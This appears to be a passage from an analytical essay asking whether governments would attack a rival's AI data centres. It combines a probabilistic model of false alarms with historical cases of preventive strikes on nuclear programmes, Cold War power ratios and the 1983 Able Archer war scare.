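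Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 situations like this, and the alarm goes off in 80 of those 100. It also goes off in 180 of the 900 situations without danger. Although the alarm seems fairly reliable, only 80 of its 260 warnings, or 31 percent, are correct, because situations without danger are so much more common.

In the threshold model, 31 percent is enough for war at a cost of 0.2, where the threshold is 26 percent, but not at a cost of 0.3, where it is 44 percent. At a cost of 0.4, the alarm is enough only for a state that expects its rival to destroy it.

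The government's initial estimate matters at least as much as the alarm. If it started at 5 percent, the same alarm would raise its estimate to only 17 percent, and it would not fight a war with expected losses of 0.2. If it started at 20 percent, the alarm would raise its estimate to 50 percent, and it would fight even with expected losses of 0.3. Two governments could therefore look at the same photographs of a data centre and reach opposite decisions because reading about superintelligence had given one of them a higher initial estimate.

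If a second alarm of the same quality is independent of the first, the two together raise the estimate from 10 percent to 64 percent. But two agencies that rely on the same satellite pictures, or the same press release from Anthropic, do not provide independent evidence, and a leader who treated their alarms as independent would be far too confident.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If there were no decisive lead and the government checked every three months, with each check independent of the last, it would have an 83 percent chance of at least one false alarm within two years. Leaders might learn to ignore the alarm, which would protect them from a needless war but also make them slower to respond to a real danger. No one knows the true error rates, because there has never been a confirmed decisive lead in AI on which to test an alarm.

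A careful government would look for indicators that fail in different ways. For example, it can learn little about an owner's purpose from a new data centre, and it can't use test results to judge what a model can do until the developer has finished the model. The ratings below are rough judgements, and information from a good spy inside a laboratory could change most of them.

| Indicator | What a rival can see | Lead time | Ease of concealment |
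|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre size and power | Large sites are clearly visible, but not what they are doing | Months to years | Hard for one huge site, easier for many small or rented ones |
| Chip stocks | Sales and shipments give a partial picture | Months to years | Moderate, through smuggling or foreign rental |
| Training compute of a particular model | Very little unless the developer publishes details | Usually none, since estimates follow release | Easy |
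| Scores on public benchmarks | Clear for released models | Little or none | Easy, by delaying release |
| A specific dangerous ability | Testable in open-weight models, mostly hidden in military ones | Months at best, perhaps none | Easy for a secret system |
| AI's share of AI research | Only what companies choose to announce | Possibly months before a large jump | Very easy |
| AI investment and revenue | Fairly clear, except for state spending | Possibly years, but with many false alarms | Moderate |
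| National growth and industrial output | Clear after several years of data | Probably too late | Hard to hide, though a state can publish false figures |

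## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes, 1960 to 2026

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s they have had to decide, often on poor evidence, whether to attack a rival's programme before it could produce a bomb. In peacetime they have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor produces, or enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the one form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. That form makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Most power stations use fuel with up to 5 percent, and bomb designers usually want about 90 percent. To make either material, a state has to build large, specialised plants, which an enemy can try to find and destroy.

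### Which programmes draw an attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It counts a state as having seriously considered an attack if its leader authorised an attack that never took place, if it asked another country to help, or if a leader or cabinet-level official argued for an attack in private. It does not treat press speculation as sufficient evidence.

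Fuhrmann and Kreps expected a state to feel most threatened by a rival's nuclear programme if the two states had a history of violent conflict, the rival's government was highly autocratic, and their foreign policies were very different. The data supported this explanation. In their statistical model, the estimated effect of violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Zero would mean no effect, and the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.9 and 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate, which rules out a slip in the calculation but not a mistake in classifying the cases.

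Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, distinguish between what makes governments talk about an attack and what makes them carry one out. States are much more likely to consider attacking an autocracy's nuclear programme than a democracy's. Actual attacks typically also require a history of violent conflict, and most took place during wars that had already begun. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2012, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Israel carried out both, so the pattern may reflect Israel's situation as much as any general rule about states.

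The 2010 study also found, surprisingly, that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. But every target in the study lacked nuclear weapons, so a government cannot infer from this finding what would happen if it bombed a nuclear power. Individual cases also suggest that fear of the consequences can deter an attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. India never attacked the plant, partly because it feared international condemnation.

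Fuhrmann lists several other planned attacks that were never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the North Korean crisis of 1994, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the North Korean programme. They made a deal instead, which halted the crisis for some years. A government can therefore find a rival's programme intolerable and still not attack it, if the rival accepts a deal that makes the programme less dangerous.

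### China before its first test

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China "would so upset the world political scene [that] it would be intolerable". Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its nuclear efforts. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how his administration and the next one responded.

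In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, sent a list of options against China that ranged from propaganda through sabotage and blockade to air strikes, and included using a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected Chinese target. They did not recommend acting alone. They thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender, so Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb because, he said, the countries without one shouted loudest.

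Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether Chinese forces would shoot down aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou. He did not want a repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

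American officials wanted to stop China before its first nuclear test, so they needed to know when that test would happen. Spy planes and satellites gave them useful photographs, but the CIA's analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and underestimated the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In 1963 officials calculated that Lanzhou could hold about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it would need to make bomb-grade uranium. It was producing such uranium by mid-January 1964.

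On 26 August 1964 the American intelligence agencies reported that China's test site could be ready in two months, but they did not expect a test before the end of the year, because they believed China would be short of plutonium. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October. The photographs of the test site had been a good indicator, but the analysts discounted them because they wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium.

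Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had studied how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded that it would not "alter the real relations of power" among the major states, because the United States could hit China and China could not hit back. In the threshold model's terms, he expected p2, the rival's future chance of winning a war, to barely rise. In April 1964 he completed a second study, on methods of attack. He found that bombers would need too many flights, that the CIA had no suitable agents in China, and that a 100-man team from Taiwan could do great damage but could not destroy a plant completely. He also suspected that the United States had not found all the targets. He thought that even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps only four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt its plants underground.

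On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that a Chinese test was better than an "unprovoked unilateral" American attack. The administration would consider bombing China's nuclear plants only if the two countries were already fighting. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador once more and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

China's nuclear programme advanced between Kennedy's calling it "intolerable" and Lyndon Johnson's decision to tolerate it. But by then there was a new president, the analysis was better, an election was weeks away, and Johnson did not want China to join the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think Kennedy probably never saw Robert Johnson's first study, and he died before the second. They do not claim to know what he would have done. The episode is a reason to be sceptical when a leader calls a rival's lead in AI intolerable,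 at least until somebody has worked out what an attack would involve.

The Chinese case also shows how little outsiders may know at the time. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents that Burr and Richelson used show detailed contingency plans, joint work with Taiwan on commando raids, and Bundy himself approaching the Soviet ambassador. One important interview stayed secret until 1994, thirty years after the Chinese test. If officials in Beijing or Washington are now drawing up plans against each other's data centres, the public might not learn of it until the 2050s.

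### Moscow's turn

By 1969 the Soviet Union had come to see China as more dangerous. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear installations. Kennedy's envoy had taken nearly the same question to Khrushchev six years earlier.

China had already tested a hydrogen bomb, so the Soviet Union could not have been trying to prevent it from becoming a nuclear power. The Soviet red line, if there was one, seems to have concerned China's behaviour on the border. The Soviet Union did not attack, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it ever intended to. The threat may still have worked, because Chinese leaders feared a strike and agreed to border talks that autumn. Historians with access to many of the documents still argue about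 whether the diplomat's hint was a real inquiry, a bluff or both.

The case is relevant to AI because it involved two nuclear powers. China's arsenal was small and its missiles could not reach most of the Soviet Union, so a Soviet leader could imagine destroying the arsenal. Fuhrmann gives other examples of states that considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's facilities, and one of a state that did. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed by a long way. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment and had less to lose than a state at peace.

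### Osirak and the fuel deadline

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had been worried for years and had proposed joint strikes to Iran in 1977, before the Iranian revolution. Iranian jets had slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran.

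Israel's deadline was the reactor's start-up. Bombing the reactor once it was fuelled and running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, wanted to strike before then. American officials had considered the same problem in 1963, when they arranged for a spy plane with an infrared camera to fly over Baotou and check whether the supposed reactor was hot, since a hot reactor would have been off limits. A deadline like this lets the attacker's planners know how long they can wait, but it also pushes them to attack while the evidence about the rival's purpose is still weak.

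The evidence for Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was open to dispute. International inspectors monitored the reactor, and France had supplied it only for peaceful use. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and spoke of another Holocaust. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, condemned the attack. Even if Begin was right about Saddam's intentions, the reactor was years away from giving Iraq a bomb, so the attack was preventive rather than pre-emptive.

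Whether the raid helped is still controversial. In its favour, it destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's programme, and France refused to help the programme again. But according to Harvard's Belfer Center, the attack led to a much more focused and determined Iraqi effort to get nuclear weapons, and by the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq was nearly able to build them. This later effort relied on enriched uranium and secret sites. American bombers missed some of these sites in 1991 because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

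Both accounts can be true. The raid probably closed the plutonium route to a bomb for a time and gave Saddam a reason to pursue another that was harder to detect. Nobody can know how far he would have gone if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

Fuhrmann and Kreps examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that some hindered the target's progress. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays, and the wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where to aim. The attacks that worked best came long before the target was close to having a nuclear weapon. But an early attack is also the hardest to justify and the most likely to hit a country that would never have built one.

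### Two governments, one reactor

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the US Air Force could destroy the target "no sweat", but he refused. His reason, quoted by Fuhrmann, was that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium.

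Israel bombed the reactor that September, before Syria could start it. Its threshold for attacking was much the same as in 1981. Few governments complained about the raid. Israel at first stayed silent about it, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, and Syria bulldozed the ruins to hide what had been there.

Israel and the United States were close allies with largely the same evidence, but they disagreed about whether to attack Syria's nuclear programme. Israel was within easy reach of a Syrian bomb and had fought Syria in several wars, whereas the United States was far away and already fighting in Iraq. For similar reasons, an estimate of America's lead in AI could alarm China but not Britain or Japan.

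### Iran: sabotage first

The Iranian case lasted longer than the others and involved nearly every rung of the escalation ladder. In 2002 Iranian dissidents revealed that the government was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. Warnings, negotiations and covert attacks then went on side by side for nearly twenty years.

The best-known covert attack used the Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010. Reporters traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. The worm targeted Iran's Natanz plant, which enriched uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. The plant's control system had no connection to the internet, so the worm had to enter on someone's equipment, perhaps a memory stick. It then changed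 the speed of the centrifuges until many of them broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010. It replaced them and went on producing enriched uranium, so one of the most sophisticated cyberattacks in history probably delayed the programme by only months, or perhaps a year. The attack may also have helped the United States diplomatically if it persuaded Israel to put off bombing.

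Stuxnet did not work as a signal while it was secret, because Iranian engineers seem to have spent months blaming the failures on bad parts or their own mistakes. Later sabotage was more obvious, and Iran answered by enriching further. After an explosion cut power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage will teach a rival to hold back, but this explosion gave Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to go faster.

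### The red line of 2012

Netanyahu drew his red line at the United Nations on 27 September 2012, near the top of a cartoon bomb. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it finished the middle stage of enrichment, to 20 percent. Reaching that level takes roughly nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to the 90 percent that a bomb needs. Analysts usually took his line to mean about 240 kilograms of the uranium compound that centrifuges use, enriched to 20 percent, which would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

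IAEA inspectors regularly weighed Iran's uranium enriched to 20 percent, so anyone could track how much Iran had. The table compares the total Iran had made with the amount it still held in a form ready to feed into centrifuges.

| IAEA report | Total produced (kg) | Still in stock (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 |
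| August 2013 | 373 | 186 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 |

Iran's total production crossed the line in the winter after Netanyahu's speech, but its stock never did, because Iran was turning much of the material into a solid for reactor fuel. Its engineers could have turned the solid back, but that would have taken time and carried some risk of discovery. Israel accepted the stock as the measure, or at least did not attack.

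The slowing growth of the stock is consistent with Iran deliberately staying just below the line. If so, the numerical red line worked, and it depended on inspectors whom both sides could more or less believe. But Iran also had a reactor that needed the fuel and was moving towards negotiations with the United States, so it might have converted the uranium anyway. Under an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran promised to give up its 20 percent stock, and a fuller deal followed in 2015.

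The size of the stock also did not reflect Iran's other choices. While Iran kept its stock under 240 kilograms, it installed more centrifuges, including some at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. Each addition shortened the time it would need to make bomb material later. Lebovic's objection about intent also applies, since a country might hold its stock at 196 kilograms out of caution or while it prepared to move faster.

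In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned of a different deadline. He said Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which so much of its programme would be deep underground that Israeli bombs could no longer stop it. The United States could wait longer because its bombers carried much heavier weapons. Barak's deadline depended on what Israel's own forces could destroy, so Iran could reach it by moving facilities underground, even if it enriched no more uranium. A government might reason the same way about a rival that was moving its AI systems into protected sites. Barak's warning is some evidence against the view that hardening a programme always makes an attack less likely.

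### From the red line to war

President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. By 2022 Iran held more uranium enriched to 20 percent than the limit Netanyahu had set in 2012, plus a growing stock enriched to 60 percent. That limit had seemed urgent when he set it, but Israel kept to sabotage and did not carry out the threatened bombing, perhaps because it still could not destroy Fordow and expected heavy retaliation.

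Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in January 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly, Iran had spread its programme over many sites, and its scientists could rebuild what they lost. Their prediction held for thirteen years. The first of those conditions changed in April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel after an Israeli strike on the Iranian consulate in Damascus. The two countries attacked each other more heavily in October.

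Attacking Iran became less risky during the same year. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had been Iran's main threat of retaliation, and damaged Iran's air defences. The Syrian government, Iran's ally, collapsed in December. These changes lowered c, the cost of war in the threshold model, and they explain the timing at least as well as anything that happened inside Iran's enrichment plants.

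Iran's uranium stockpile had also become more alarming. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency considers about 42 kilograms enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had the material for roughly ten. Trump had given Iran about 60 days to reach a new agreement. Israel attacked nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, a day after that deadline passed and the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations.

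Israel said that Iran had taken secret steps towards building a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building one. Everyone had the same figures for uranium but disagreed about what a few Iranian scientists were doing with designs and what Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had decided. Trump nonetheless joined the attack on 22 June. American bombers hit Fordow and Natanz with heavy bombs that Israel lacked, and a submarine fired missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Iran also fired at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed two days after the American raid.

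Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the programme. A leaked early American assessment put the delay at months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. After the bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspections had been the best source of information about the programme. They had measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium to within a kilogram, but inspectors could no longer confirm where the 441 kilograms were, and rival governments had to guess how much remained.

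On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in a much larger campaign, and killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated across the region, and the fighting included strikes on data centres in March. The two governments gave the nuclear programme as one of their reasons, but they also attacked Iran's missiles, navy and leadership, so the war is poor evidence of how much nuclear progress they would tolerate. It suggests that the 2025 strikes had not made them feel safe for long.

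Iran's case is the clearest example of governments moving from warnings and cyber sabotage to open force, but the escalation was not steady. The Stuxnet worm came before Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon bomb at the UN in 2012, and the 2015 nuclear agreement eased the conflict for three years. Nor did a fixed level of enrichment trigger each step. Israel held back as Iran reached levels it had called unacceptable, then attacked when it was more likely to avoid serious consequences.

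### Would an AI project make a similar target?

Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 were easy targets for Israel in several ways. Neither country could do much to retaliate, each had one critical site, and each was about to take a visible step that would make bombing harder. Iran in 2025 had many sites and no single last moment to strike. The table compares these cases with the two Chinese cases and a leading AI project in the United States or China.

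| Target | How it could retaliate | Critical sites | Last clear moment to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Against Taiwan or American bases in Asia | Several, with one misidentified | The first test | No attack |
| China, 1969 | With a small nuclear arsenal and a large army | Several | Already past | Threats, then talks |
| Iraq, 1981 | Weakly, while at war with Iran | One | Loading the fuel | Israel destroyed the site |
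| Syria, 2007 | Weakly against a much stronger enemy | One | Starting the reactor | Israel destroyed the site |
| Iran, 2025 | With missiles, but with its allies badly weakened | Several, one inside a mountain | None that everyone recognised | Israel and the United States bombed several sites |
| AI project in the United States or China | With nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and conventional forces | Several large ones, with copies of models elsewhere | None visible from outside | No known attack |

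The only feature common to all three attacked programmes is that the states running them had a weak ability to retaliate, and this is where American and Chinese AI projects differ from them most clearly. A few cases cannot prove that this weakness was decisive, but Iran became a target when its ability to retaliate had declined, and Lyndon Johnson left China alone partly because he feared a wider war. The record gives little reason to think that either superpower would bomb the other's data centres in peacetime, even if it was badly frightened.

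Most of the other differences also suggest that attacking a data centre would achieve less than attacking a reactor. Osirak could not run anywhere else, whereas a company that has copied its model to a second site still has the model after losing the first. Iraq also needed a French supplier to replace its reactor, and the supplier might refuse. An American company could order new chips the next day, though it might wait a long time for delivery. Export controls would make replacement harder for China. The nearest equivalent to fuelling a reactor is the end of a training run, when the developer can copy the result. An attack on the data centre achieves much less after that, so a frightened rival would have a reason to hurry. But nobody outside can see when a run finishes, so a rival that wanted to be sure of acting in time would have to attack very early.

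A state judging a rival's AI would also have no equivalent of a uranium stockpile to measure. Inspectors measured Iran's uranium almost to the kilogram, and well-informed governments still disagreed about whether Iran was building a bomb. With AI, they would disagree about how much capability a rival had as well as what it was for. A state could set a limit on a rival's chips or electricity, as Israel did on Iran's uranium. But a kilogram of 60 percent enriched uranium is equally useful in anyone's bomb, while the same chips can produce a much better model after a change in method.

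Only some of the predictors in the study by Fuhrmann and Kreps clearly apply to the United States and China. The two have very different foreign policies, and American officials worry about what an autocratic government would do with powerful AI. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, which suggests that Washington is more likely to consider attacking a Chinese project than Beijing is to consider attacking an American one. But American and Chinese troops have not fought a war against each other since Korea in the early 1950s, and a history of violent conflict usually distinguished cases where states attacked from those where they only discussed it.

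If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, each would have less to lose by attacking the other's data centres, and its commanders would have ordinary military reasons to do so. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear plants but were willing to consider one if the two countries were already at war. Most attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941 took place during wars that were already under way. Short of war, the nuclear record makes covert sabotage much more plausible than bombing. Iran's programme was sabotaged for about fifteen years before it was first bombed.

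## Numerical lines in arms control and Cold War warning systems

Israel's 2012 limit on Iran's uranium was a fixed amount, but other governments have tried to quantify how far they could safely fall behind a rival. The Japanese navy set its minimum at 70 percent of American strength, and a KGB computer program treated Soviet power below 40 percent of American power as dangerous. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union instead agreed to limit their missile defences, and each could check the other's compliance from space.

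### Seventy percent of the American fleet

In the early twentieth century, Japanese naval planners expected that an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan. They assumed that an attacker in that position would need a fleet 1.5 times as large as the defender's. By that reasoning, Japan would be reasonably safe with more than two-thirds of American strength. At 70 percent, it would face a fleet 1.43 times as large as its own and could hope to win, but at 60 percent the ratio would rise to 1.67 and it should expect to lose.

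American officers had reached much the same conclusion. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an encyclopedia article from 1914-1918-online, explains that this is why the American delegates at the Washington naval conference wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent. A deal was harder to reach because the two navies agreed on the ratio at which the advantage would shift, so any ratio that reassured one would alarm the other.

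The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships, the largest warships, and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 for the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets. The Japanese delegates answered that their fleet was already 70.5 percent as strong as America's. Their leader, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, reportedly told the press that Japan should have "slightly greater than 60 percent". Hughes told his ambassador in a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, to do his utmost to stop Tokyo from insisting on a change.

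American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so Hughes knew, without Kato realizing it, that Tokyo would accept 60 percent if it had to. The Japanese navy sincerely believed in its 70 percent line, but the government was willing to retreat from it.

In return, Kato obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that this improved Japan's chances in battle, because an American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker. If, for example, the ban raised the strength an attacker needed from 1.5 to 1.7 times the defender's, Japan would need only 59 percent of American strength, and Hughes's ratio would be just enough. The ratio Japan needed therefore depended on factors that the ratio did not count, such as bases.

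Kato also wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Washington. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw mutual limits could help Japan by shrinking the American fleet too. An American essay, *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), reprinted by Teaching American History, called the quarrel over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. That seems too cynical, since Kato had to silence vigorous protests from his own officers before he could accept 60 percent.

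### The ratio and the road to Pearl Harbor

The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. A 1930 conference in London extended the limits to smaller ships and allowed Japan nearly 70 percent of American strength in them overall, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Naval officers who opposed the deal accused Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi of overriding the emperor's military advisers, and an ultranationalist shot him that November.

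In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded full naval equality with the United States and Britain, and walked out of the next naval conference in 1936 when they refused. Domestic politics and national pride, rather than any change in Pacific geography, had raised its stated requirement from 70 percent to 100 percent.

Japan had stayed below its original line for more than a decade without attacking the United States. It responded to an "intolerable" ratio first by bargaining and later by building more ships. Then in 1940 Congress approved an enormous expansion of the American navy. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet would have about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941, but only 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Naval leaders used these projections to argue that if war was coming, Japan should fight soon.

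This is close to the threshold model, since the forecast of decline seems to have mattered more than the ratio itself. The ratio was near Japan's old target when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. But Japan also had a more urgent deadline. It was at war in China, and the United States had cut off its oil in the summer of 1941. Without new supplies, its fleet would have run out of fuel within a couple of years.

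### The KGB's score

Four decades later, Soviet intelligence tried to measure relative power by computer. The best-known account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review that the US government declassified in 2015. The board, which advised the president on intelligence, studied hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews.

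The program's name, VRYAN, stood for "surprise nuclear missile attack" in Russian. The KGB reportedly began using it in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leaders, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a program. The program combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength. The data reflected what Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the program up to date, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

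VRYAN scored Soviet power on a scale that set American power at 100. The specialists considered 60 safe and 70 a desirable margin, while a score below 40 meant the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The review gives no other scores, so the score at the height of the scare in November 1983 is unknown.

The KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a measure of relative power as a warning of attack. A score of 39 would have shown that the Soviet Union was weak, but not that any American leader wanted a war.

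It is also unclear what the Soviet Union would have done if the score had fallen below 40. The KGB and the military were supposed to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. But the board found no sign that anyone had linked the program to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans around its scores. A score below 40 may have meant war, or only an urgent warning to the leadership.

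The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for direct signs of an approaching attack, including movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles lists others, such as unusually full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. From February 1983, officers in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new. The officers in London who worked on this did not believe an attack was near, but their station sent alarming material because Moscow wanted it, and this became some of the evidence that seemed to confirm Moscow's fear.

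### The Able Archer exercise

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year's version included new procedures and messages that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American crews also practised with realistic dummy warheads.

Soviet planners expected a real attack to begin under cover of an exercise, as their own invasion of Czechoslovakia had in 1968. The timing made this exercise more worrying. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets calculated would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes.

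Soviet air units in central Europe stopped most flights from 4 to 10 November, apparently to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft had to be ready within 30 minutes. American officers noticed unusual activity but did not raise their own alert, and the Soviet alert ended on 11 November. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the officers had made the right choice "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

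### How serious was the scare?

In 1984, American intelligence agencies dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda, and the board thought they had been far too confident in doing so. It had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how much. Kaplan (2021) goes further in *Apocalypse Averted*. He reads newly released documents as showing that top Soviet leaders thought the war game was real, and that the two sides came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

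Miles disputes the accounts of a near-disaster, most of which go back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Using archives from former Soviet allies, Miles argues that the warning system was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it were still to come. Its makers did not finish their list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered it a waste of time. Soviet officials' memoirs describe the shooting down of the Korean airliner as the dangerous moment of 1983 and don't mention Able Archer.

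Andropov's statements could support either side. In May 1981, when he ran the KGB, he told its officers that an American first strike was possible. In July he told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were unwilling to start a war. He thought they wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war", which is the milder form of the fear of dominance.

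Miles has the stronger case about the Politburo, since no known Soviet document shows it considering a pre-emptive strike. But many Soviet military and KGB files remain closed, and his evidence does not explain away the alert in central Europe. Air force commanders probably took real precautions without their leaders expecting war. The two accounts of VRYAN also conflict, because the board describes a working program that sent reports to the Politburo. They may partly describe different things: a model that compared the superpowers' strength and a wider system for detecting an attack. Either way, nobody has shown that a score caused the alert. Historians are still correcting each other on basic facts such as the exercise's dates, as in a letter that Unredacted republished as *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017).

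Western governments also misjudged how strong the Soviet Union felt. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* says that Australia's main intelligence agency thought Moscow had strategic superiority when Moscow believed it was falling behind. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a study that found a similar error in Washington, where analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Soviet fear. After reading the reports of 1983, President Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with them face to face (National Security Archive, 2013).

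The board's main recommendation was that analysts facing such doubts should estimate both the probability of each explanation and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was only a 20 percent chance that Soviet fear was sincere. If ignoring sincere fear could start a nuclear war, while accommodating a bluff would only make the exercise less realistic, NATO should have changed the exercise.

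### Why a shield can look like a threat

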